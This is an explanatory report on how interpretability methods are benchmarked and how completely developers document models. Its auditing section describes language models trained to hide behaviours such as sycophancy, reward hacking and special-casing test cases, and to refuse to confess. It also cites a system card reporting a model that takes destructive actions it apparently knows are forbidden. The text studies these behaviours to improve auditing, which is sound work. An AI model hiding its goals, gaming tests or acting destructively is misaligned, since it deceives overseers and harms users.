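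Each *InterpBench* network carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. *InterpBench* argues that its networks can still screen out bad methods, because a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. This is plausible but unproven. A method could do badly on an artificially trained network because of a quirk of its training, and work better on an ordinary one. Success on these networks is even weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a language model, because they lack the overlap between tasks that makes real models hard to interpret.

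Researchers can also use known circuits to test explanations of what the components do. The tests so far mostly check whether a method finds the right components. A reader can't learn from a correct list of 26 attention heads what any of them contributes, and people still work most of that out by hand. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark that uses the *InterpBench* models to test AI agents on this task.

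### SAEBench

Researchers have proposed many designs for sparse autoencoders, usually on the grounds that a new one rebuilds activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) doubted that this was the right test. An autoencoder could rebuild activations perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature, and nobody would learn anything from it. For *SAEBench*, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and scored them on eight metrics:

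| Metric | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much of its ability to predict text survives |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Try to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few features |
| Feature absorption | Look for gaps where a general feature fails because a more specific one has taken over |
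| RAVEL | Change one fact about a thing without changing the others |
| Unlearning | Suppress biology features and see whether the model loses biology but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier that confuses profession with gender, delete the gender features and see whether the confusion goes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the features for one class and see whether only that class's classifier suffers |

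Absorption shows why reconstruction accuracy can mislead. A feature might activate on 95% of the words that begin with S but fail on an arbitrary 5%, because features for those words already imply the letter. Training favours having fewer active features, so the general feature stays off for those words. Anyone using it to detect words beginning with S would miss them without knowing which ones.

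The main finding was that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual numbers of active features, although they were slightly worse than some rivals at rebuilding activations. Larger dictionaries generally helped every design to rebuild activations, but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate. Choosing a design by how well it rebuilds activations, the traditional test, would therefore often have meant picking the wrong one for other purposes. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also report that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tasks.

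### What an audit found

Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A year later, Chanin (2026), who had helped write *SAEBench*, audited most of the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

The simplest of the audit's three tests was to score one SAE five times with different random seeds. Nothing about the SAE had changed, so any difference was noise. With 50 features deleted, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. For two SAEs scored once each, Chanin calculates the smallest difference worth trusting as about 3.93 standard deviations:

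3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083

That threshold is nearly as large as the score itself, so a researcher who got 0.06 for one design and 0.13 for another could not tell from those scores which was better. For sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing, the threshold was 0.008 on a score of 0.800.

Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. A sensible metric should rise as training proceeds, but both SCR and TPP fell with 500 features deleted. With only 10 deleted, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

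To check the metrics against known answers, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and compared each metric's ranking of the SAEs with how closely their features matched the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Sparse probing's correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 on features the SAEs could have learned. TPP's was −0.03 with 10 features deleted. It was higher, at 0.42, on a control set of features that the SAEs were too small to learn, where a good metric should have shown no relation. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features deleted but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with 10 deleted, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

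Chanin had also co-written the artificial test, and real activations may not resemble it. But SCR and TPP failed on real activations too.

The best surviving metric is sae-probes. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original sparse probing, and tunes its classifiers more carefully. But it has trouble detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 measurements could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from chance. Two were versions of sae-probes, one was RAVEL's combined score, and the other four measured how well the SAE rebuilt activations, a kind of evidence that *SAEBench* had warned against relying on. On several other metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

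The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker but still stands. Leaving out SCR and TPP, they still led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, though Chanin didn't audit absorption. Claims that a small design change improved a benchmark score are much more doubtful, especially if the researchers trained each version only once.

### Do the features work?

If an SAE has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature should detect text about the bridge, and turning the feature up should make the model generate such text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts for each of four locations in two Gemma-2 models. A language model wrote the example texts, including difficult ones that used related words in another sense.

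A detection score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it. SAEs scored 0.695. Difference-in-means, which just subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, scored 0.942. The main problem seems to have been the SAE features' labels, which another language model had written. When Wu and colleagues chose the best feature for each concept using example texts instead of the labels, the SAE score rose to 0.917. That was only slightly above the 0.914 scored by a classifier that counted words and never looked inside the model.

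For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a response that mentions the concept in every line but ignores the instruction gets zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894, difference-in-means 0.239 and SAEs 0.165. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept lowered the SAE steering score slightly, to 0.157.

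Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this underrated SAEs. They matched features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only features that also had a strong effect on the model's output. With these features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*, but still less well than prompting. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Wu and colleagues had selected features only for detecting a concept, and a feature that detects a concept well may not control it. Jørgensen and Hansen's test was also easier, because they kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and may find no good feature for it.

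They also call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. A company that wants its chatbot to mention baseball should still use a prompt. The unfairness matters more when someone uses steering to check a feature's label, because a feature that makes the model write about baseball is probably about baseball, even if a prompt works better.

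### From small models to deployed ones

The largest model in these main comparisons has 9 billion parameters, and most of the tasks have one-word answers. Some results do seem to hold across models. Chanin repeated the noise test on SAEs from other model families and found similar patterns, and attribution methods did well on *MIB* for models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1.

Other results changed with size even within this narrow range. On SCR, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the metric to work, though SCR's faults may have contributed. In *AxBench*, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma-2 to about 1.07 on the larger, while SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both. A ranking from a small model is therefore a reasonable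 guide to which methods to try first on a larger one, but not to how they will score.

A developer that wants to cite one of these methods in a system card would do better to repeat the test on the model it is releasing. Swaps and deletions can be run on large models too, but they require access to the model's activations. A deployer that reaches the model through a vendor's website can't run them because it lacks that access.

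*MIB* concentrates on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time, and *RAVEL* generally uses only facts that the model gets right, because both are meant to explain how models succeed. But a city whose permit software keeps missing smoke alarms needs to know why the software fails. A method that can locate the circuit behind a correct answer may or may not help with that, and testing whether it does would require a model with a known fault and someone trying to find it.

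## Do interpretability methods help people find faults, and do published documents report them?

Most interpretability benchmarks, including MIB and SAEBench, don't test whether a method would help people find faults, such as the one that makes a city's permit software keep missing smoke alarms.

### Three levels of evidence

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded tests give explanations to users doing their real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded tests give people, often without special training, a simplified task. Functionally grounded tests use no people and measure a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

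In an application-grounded test of the permit software, researchers would count the faults Seattle's reviewers caught in real plans, some shown with heatmaps and some without. In a human-grounded test, members of the public might look at a plan and a heatmap and predict the software's decision, a task known as forward simulation. A functionally grounded test would delete the highlighted pixels and measure the change in the output.

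Application-grounded tests matter most to a deployer because they measure the result it wants. With the other two kinds of test, the deployer has to assume that success carries over to the job. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies for methods that are not yet mature, for cases where experiments on people would be unethical, and for kinds of model that earlier experiments with people have validated. But they leave open which proxies suit which real tasks. They also recommend comparing a method with explanations written by people. That comparison matters because a heatmap may be more useful than no explanation but less useful than a colleague's note.

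These tests are expensive, since they take up specialists' time, and a result for doctors may not apply to permit reviewers. Most experiments with people therefore use simplified tasks.

### Seeing the formula and missing the error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four randomised experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but some people had a model that used two features of an apartment and others had one that used eight. Within each group, some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions.

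The formula was a simple sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Unlike a heatmap, it was a perfectly faithful explanation, because it was the model itself.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at forward simulation. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though its estimates there were better than theirs.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overvalued it because its formula did not account for the mismatch. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

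The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

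The evidence about errors comes from very few apartments. The three-bathroom apartment was invented. On a real apartment with two bathrooms and one bedroom, both groups departed from the model's predictions by similar amounts, though people who saw the formula ended up further from the true price. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee, and a professional reviewer might be more alert. Still, the remedies are cheap enough for a city to try. Reviewers could look at a plan before seeing the software's result, and the software could flag plans unlike those in its training data.

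### Planted faults in an image classifier

The apartment buyers had the error in front of them, but an investigator often has to find a fault that nobody has noticed. Researchers can plant a fault to test whether investigators can find it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger in the input and a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork. The classifier labelled photographs containing a fork as cicadas about 31% of the time.

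Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature-attribution methods on pictures that already contained a trigger patch, measuring how well each heatmap matched the patch's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. The test was generous, because someone who already has pictures with the trigger can notice the model's wrong answers without a heatmap.

Feature synthesis methods don't need such pictures. They generate images that push the model towards a chosen answer, so an investigator who chooses "cicada" might get an image that looks like a fork. The researchers tested nine of these methods, including two of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. None of the methods helped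 people identify the styles.

Finding faults in practice is harder than this, because investigators aren't given a list of eight possible causes or told which wrong answer to investigate. Casper and colleagues also point out that models tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest. One team beat the 49% record, but the styles remained hard to find. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers by any method, and two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is encouraging because the entrants had no list to choose from. But both successful entries compared the faulty classifier with a clean one, and a city that has bought a single model from a vendor has no clean version.

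### Hidden behaviour in language models

An investigator can also question a language model directly. An interpretability tool is therefore useful only if it helps the investigator find faults that questioning would miss, or find faults faster than questioning would.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers, and to hide this objective. They then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The exercise was more like a real investigation than the trojan surveys were, but four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

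Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or criticising specific laws on AI. They also trained every version not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten to be right.

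The table gives success rates across all 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and each tool was added to that.

| Addition to chat | Needs access to the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
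| Reading transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without it, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chatting. Much of the gain therefore came from trying more prompts and varying them more.

The value of looking inside the model depended on how the researchers had trained it. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from sample conversations. Each half included some models with milder training against confession and some with stronger training. With the milder training, five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and made almost no difference on the conversation-trained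 models. With the stronger training, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activity into labelled features, gave little benefit on average but helped with some behaviours. In one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with SAEs. The SAEs showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the techniques that used only prompts and a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

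Some tools made the agent perform worse by giving it false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. In other cases, the tool produced good evidence but the agent didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. Its SAE features referred to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

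*AuditBench* is fairly strong evidence that an investigator should try many varied prompts before paying for access to a model's internals, but weaker evidence about the potential of interpretability tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than the best models of late 2026 and may have missed clues that a stronger agent would follow up. All the models were narrowly retrained versions of one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that faults which emerge more diffusely in training may be harder to detect. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none. The agent wasn't penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten, but a real investigator could spend weeks following them up.

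Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested stronger agents on a narrower skill. They planted no fault. Instead, they gave an agent a concept, such as text in Portuguese or a tax filing, and asked it to find the matching feature among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model. The agent wrote test texts, saw which features they activated and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues compared it with a feature that experts had chosen, in three ways:

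| Score | What it measures | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | How prominent the feature is, relative to the experts' choice | 75.35 | 100.00 |
| Activation | How well it separates texts with the concept from texts without it | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | How much turning it up adds the concept to the model's output | 31.47 | 57.75 |

Three different agents had the best scores. Kimi K3 had the highest average, at 65.82 against the experts' 85.56. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that detects a concept, but much worse at finding one that controls the output. The steering comparison somewhat favours the experts, because some of their features came from a public list of features already known to work for steering.

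Agents that can find a named concept might help an auditor who already has a suspicion. But the hard part for the agents in *AuditBench* was forming the right suspicion, and *SAEScientist-Bench* starts after that step. *SAEScientist-Bench* also doesn't compare its agents with one that only chats with the model, so it can't show whether using the SAE is worth the extra effort.

### Explainability in model cards

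A deployer may never see a developer's interpretability evidence, even when it is useful. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared what AI ethics guidelines recommend with what developers publish. They extracted 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Two requirements concern explainability. One is to say how the model's decisions are explained and to whom, and the other is to say how the developer tested the quality of the explanations.

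None of the ten model cards contained anything on either. The sample was small and not random, and even in a random sample, zero out of ten would be compatible with about a quarter of all cards having some such information. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and the other five belonged to models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025, so this was not a sample of especially careless developers.

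The guidelines and the original model card format are partly to blame. Puhlfürß and colleagues count 21 of the 26 guidelines as covering how a model's decisions are explained, but none as covering how the explanations were tested. The model card format does not require developers to report either. A developer could follow most of the guidelines by adding a heatmap feature and describing it, without checking whether the heatmaps are faithful or help anyone.

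An empty entry can be acceptable. The developer of a general-purpose model on Hugging Face doesn't know what people will build with it, and may supply no explanation tool. For such a model, "we provide no explanations and have tested none" would be a complete answer, and a hospital reading it would know that it had to arrange its own explanations.

### A fact sheet for the explanation method

A heatmap method used with hundreds of models needs its own documentation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) presents a form for this, with 36 items in five groups. This form is separate from IBM's FactSheet for AI services and the GovAI Coalition's form for vendors.

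| Group | Example of what the author records | Why a deployer would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which kinds of model and data the method works with | To rule out a method that can't handle its model |
| Operational | How much expertise a reader needs | To avoid giving engineers' charts to applicants |
| Usability | How closely the explanation matches the model | To judge whether to believe it |
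| Safety | How much the explanation reveals about the model or its training data | To protect private records |
| Validation | Which tests the method has passed, with or without people | To see whether it has helped anyone |

The safety group covers risks that a faithfulness benchmark would miss. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant, "You would have qualified with an income of £31,200." This explanation is faithful and useful, but it reveals an exact threshold in the model, and someone who collected enough such answers could copy the model or game it. Sokol and Flach suggest rounding the threshold or giving only a direction, such as "slightly more", which makes the explanation less useful to an honest applicant.

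The safety group also includes stability, which is whether the method gives the same explanation when run again on the same input. People filling in the form are asked to say whether an answer describes the theory or the actual software, because a property that holds in theory can be lost in the code. The paper includes a completed form for LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input many times.

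Sokol and Flach's form uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels for validation, so a deployer could see at once that a method had passed only functionally grounded tests. But the form sets no minimum for validation, and Sokol and Flach acknowledge that researchers had not agreed on how to validate explanations. Like a model card, the form relies on the person who fills it in to report bad results as well as good ones.

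### Standards for explainability

A standard could set the minimum that the fact sheet lacks. The main international document so far is TS 6254, a technical specification that two international standards bodies published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers the needs of groups such as developers, auditors and people subject to a system's decisions, describes many explanation methods, and has a section on evaluating a system's explanations. But its introduction describes it as practical guidance with a non-exhaustive list of approaches, so using a listed method does not prove that the method works.

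ISO/IEC define explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A deletion test alone can't show that a system is explainable by that definition, because the test involves no human audience. A developer would have to name the audience and test whether those people understand the reasons.

The specification's final annex covers concerns and limitations. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft listed confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among the topics for this annex. A city that shows its reviewers heatmaps faces these risks, since a convincing heatmap may discourage them from questioning a wrong verdict.

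IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, approved a guide to explainable AI in February 2024. It covers the types of method, when each is suitable and how to evaluate their performance. According to IEEE's *P2976 XAI* page, a separate planned standard would set the requirements a system must meet to count as explainable, and would distinguish partly from fully explainable systems. Work on it began in 2021, and AI Standards Hub's *Standard for XAI* page still listed it as "pre-draft" in July 2024. Because existing metrics disagree so much, a pass mark based on any one of them would be hard to defend.

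### Interpretability in a system card

Developers of the most capable models have full access to the models' internals, and some now use interpretability when they assess a model for release. In its 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. According to Anthropic, its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

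If this is right, it affects the choice of remedy. A model that deletes files because it doesn't recognise that they are important may need better information, but repeating the rule may not help a model that represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead anyway. A model's actions alone might not show which problem it has.

The claim is also hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't publish Mythos 5's weights. Anyone with access to the model can look for reckless actions, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis of its activations. Calling the model "aware" is also an interpretation. Activity inside the model during forbidden actions may represent the rule, or it may be a response to words such as "delete" and "permission". To tell these apart, a developer could check whether the same activity appears when the model deletes files with permission, and whether suppressing it changes what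 the model does. The honesty-steering results in *AuditBench* are a reason for caution, because steering the models' internals made them confess to faults they didn't have.

A developer could also use an interpretability tool as a monitor to flag suspicious activity inside a model while people are using it. A monitor would be easier to test than a claim about awareness because it has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and the developer could publish both in a system card. The developer could measure the detection rate on models with planted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*. Measuring the false-alarm rate would also require running the monitor on models without a planted behaviour and having people check what it flagged.

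## How complete and accurate are the documents that developers publish?

A developer that published its monitor's detection and false-alarm rates would tell readers more than most model cards do. Many cards contain no test results, and readers who find a result still have to decide whether to believe it. A document is complete if its fields are filled in, and accurate if their contents are true. A permit-software vendor that writes "97% accurate" on its card has completed the field even if the true figure is 70%.

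Completeness is much easier to measure than accuracy, because a researcher can count filled fields without running the model. Most large studies therefore measure completeness, including some that readers could mistake for studies of accuracy.

### Counting cards on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest count of model cards, in *What's documented in AI?*. On 1 October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face had a card. That is 42.8%, although the paper's text also gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

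A program then searched each card for words that signal a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. The table gives the share of cards with each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages leave out the models with no card. Counting those too, only about one model in 15 had an evaluation section.

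Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences by topic, and it found results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Most were averages over a whole test set, not separate figures for each group. The limitations sections of the most popular models nearly always included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for production use. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but deployers can't learn from it where the model fails.

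Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 came word for word from two model-building tools that write part of the card automatically. A default setting in popular software can evidently fill in a field that most developers would otherwise skip.

Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, had examined the site three months earlier, when 39.6% of 55,280 models had a card. They read a random sample of 378 of these cards and checked whether each heading had text below it. About 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but more than half of those headings (31% of all the cards sampled) had nothing below them. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. Bhat and colleagues had also found ethics to be the rarest topic in a smaller sample of 50. A smaller share of datasets than models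 had a card (28.5%), and only 12% of the dataset cards sampled recorded who had labelled the data.

### What popular models' cards contain now

Almost every widely used open-weight model now has a model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498, or 99.6%. They found safety-specific fields in 75.2%, a licence in 85.0% and an acceptable-use policy in 21.2%.

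The 75.2% offers limited reassurance because the survey measured safety content by searching for keywords, which can't distinguish a test result from a general warning that a model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only such warnings. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, and words about harmful bias in 183.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for a range of models and rated each card's coverage of 11 categories as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. About 20% covered interpretability.

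The 100 cards used 947 different section names in total. Usage information appeared under 97 names and evaluation under 52. A deployer comparing ten models might have to look for the same fact under ten different names. This also makes automatic counts less reliable, since a program that searches for familiar words will miss sections with unusual names.

A third survey, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), found far larger gaps. Four people read the cards of 500 models for sentiment analysis, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral, and rated 39 elements of Hugging Face's template for each model. About 68% of the cards gave no information on training data, 96% gave none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% gave none on uses to avoid. For 23% of the models, the readers couldn't work out what the output meant, because the model returned "Label0" or "Label1"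 and nothing on the page explained which was positive.

### Why the surveys can't show a trend

The surveys cover different models and count different things, so their figures can't be compared directly to show how much documentation has changed. The 2022 figure of 15.4% is for cards with evaluation sections, whereas the 2025 figure of over 90% is for cards with evaluation metrics.

| Survey | Models | What counted | Result |
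|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 data | Every model with a card | Words that signal a section | Limitations in 17.4% |
| Kadasi and colleagues, 2024 data | 500 sentiment models | Four readers' ratings against a template | Bias, risks and limitations in 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues, 2025 | 100 varied models | Any mention of the category | Bias and fairness in about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 data | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Safety-related keywords | Safety content in 75.2% |

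Suppose a card's only comment on risk is "Outputs may be biased", in a paragraph about training. Chae and colleagues' search would probably count it as safety content, and Mamirov and colleagues would count it as present but rate it "mentioned only". Liang and colleagues' program might find no limitations section, and Kadasi and colleagues' readers would give it partial credit at best.

The choice of models matters just as much. Most of the 32,111 cards in the 2022 census belonged to models that hardly anyone used, many of them presumably experiments or student projects. The 2026 survey left such models out. Nearly all the models it covered had cards, but this may not be new, since models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads in 2022. To measure a trend, someone would have to repeat one of these counts with the same method on an equivalent sample.

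The surveys also appear to disagree about whether popular models are better documented. Liang and colleagues found that cards for the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a model's share of fully documented elements and its download rank. But Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in a card.

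The most likely explanation is that Chae and colleagues compared popular models only with each other, while the other two samples included models with almost no users. In Kadasi and colleagues' case, the top 100 sentiment models accounted for over 99.99% of downloads, so the other 400 in their sample had almost none. Widely used models probably have better cards than obscure ones, but among widely used models, download counts don't predict card quality. The developer's identity is a better predictor, because companies tend to write all their cards similarly. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety-related words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Chae and colleagues also counted a narrower kind of content, which may explain some of the difference.

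These findings don't show that good cards attract users, because developers may write more once a model becomes popular. When Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models, downloads rose only moderately. A card's completeness is also a poor guide to the model's quality. Kadasi and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.23 between completeness and performance on their tests.

### Did 88% of developers overstate their results?

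Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of model authors overstated performance in their cards, but the study's method can't show that performance was overstated.

About 60% of the 500 cards gave no score. The researchers excluded another 10% that did not report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight. They lost about 4% more to technical errors. If these groups don't overlap, the 88% figure is based on roughly 130 models, about a quarter of the original sample.

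Almost none of the cards identified the developer's test data, so Kadasi and colleagues could not check the scores in the usual way, by running the models on that data. They instead used three public collections: tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. About 88% of the models did worse on these than the score on their card.

A model usually does worse on text unlike the text its developer used, so a company could truthfully report an F1 of 0.90 on hotel reviews for a model that scores 0.60 on tweets. One of the study's examples of a popular model with poor results, german-sentiment-bert, came 266th out of 500 on the easier tweets, but the tweets were in English.

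The method could also have made some models look better than they are, because the researchers used each public collection in full, including the part meant for training. Among the few models whose cards named their training data, about 72% had been trained on one of these three collections, so they had already seen many of the answers.

A second test used 1,000 new Reddit comments that four students labelled by hand. The models averaged 0.41, compared with the average of 0.74 reported on their cards. But the comments were hard even for people to label, and the students' agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

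These results are good evidence that a deployer should expect a lower score than the card reports when its own text differs from the test data, but weak evidence about whether developers report scores honestly. A hospital would care about the drop whatever its cause, as with Epic's sepsis model, but the remedy depends on the cause. A developer who reported the wrong number should correct it, while one who reported the right number for hotel reviews should say that it came from hotel reviews. None of these studies estimates how many cards contain a false statement, in large part because cards that omit test details often can't be checked for accuracy.

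### Scoring the largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies that build large general-purpose models. Each company's flagship model is scored on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 questions cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers score every answer independently, and they agreed 89.4% of the time in 2025. Companies can then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the 2025 scores by 9.7 points on average.

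The Index measures completeness. IBM earned a point for stating that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and would have earned the same point if the real cost had been $20 million. A company can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier.

Some of the questions cover facts that would help outsiders check accuracy, and companies did badly on those. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this disclosure, readers can't tell how much to discount a published score, because a model trained on the questions can score highly by reproducing memorised answers.

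The table gives the scores of the nine companies that the Index rated in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

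The average for all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The average for the nine companies in the table fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 to about 49. Most of the rest of the 17-point drop came from a change in which companies the Index rated. The five it rated in 2024 but not in 2025 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, at 14.

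Even the 6-point drop reflects changes in the test as well as in companies' behaviour. For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, revised or recombined 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Some revisions made points harder to earn. For example, a company could previously get credit for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

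Some companies also stopped publishing details they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. These examples don't show how much less open the companies became overall.

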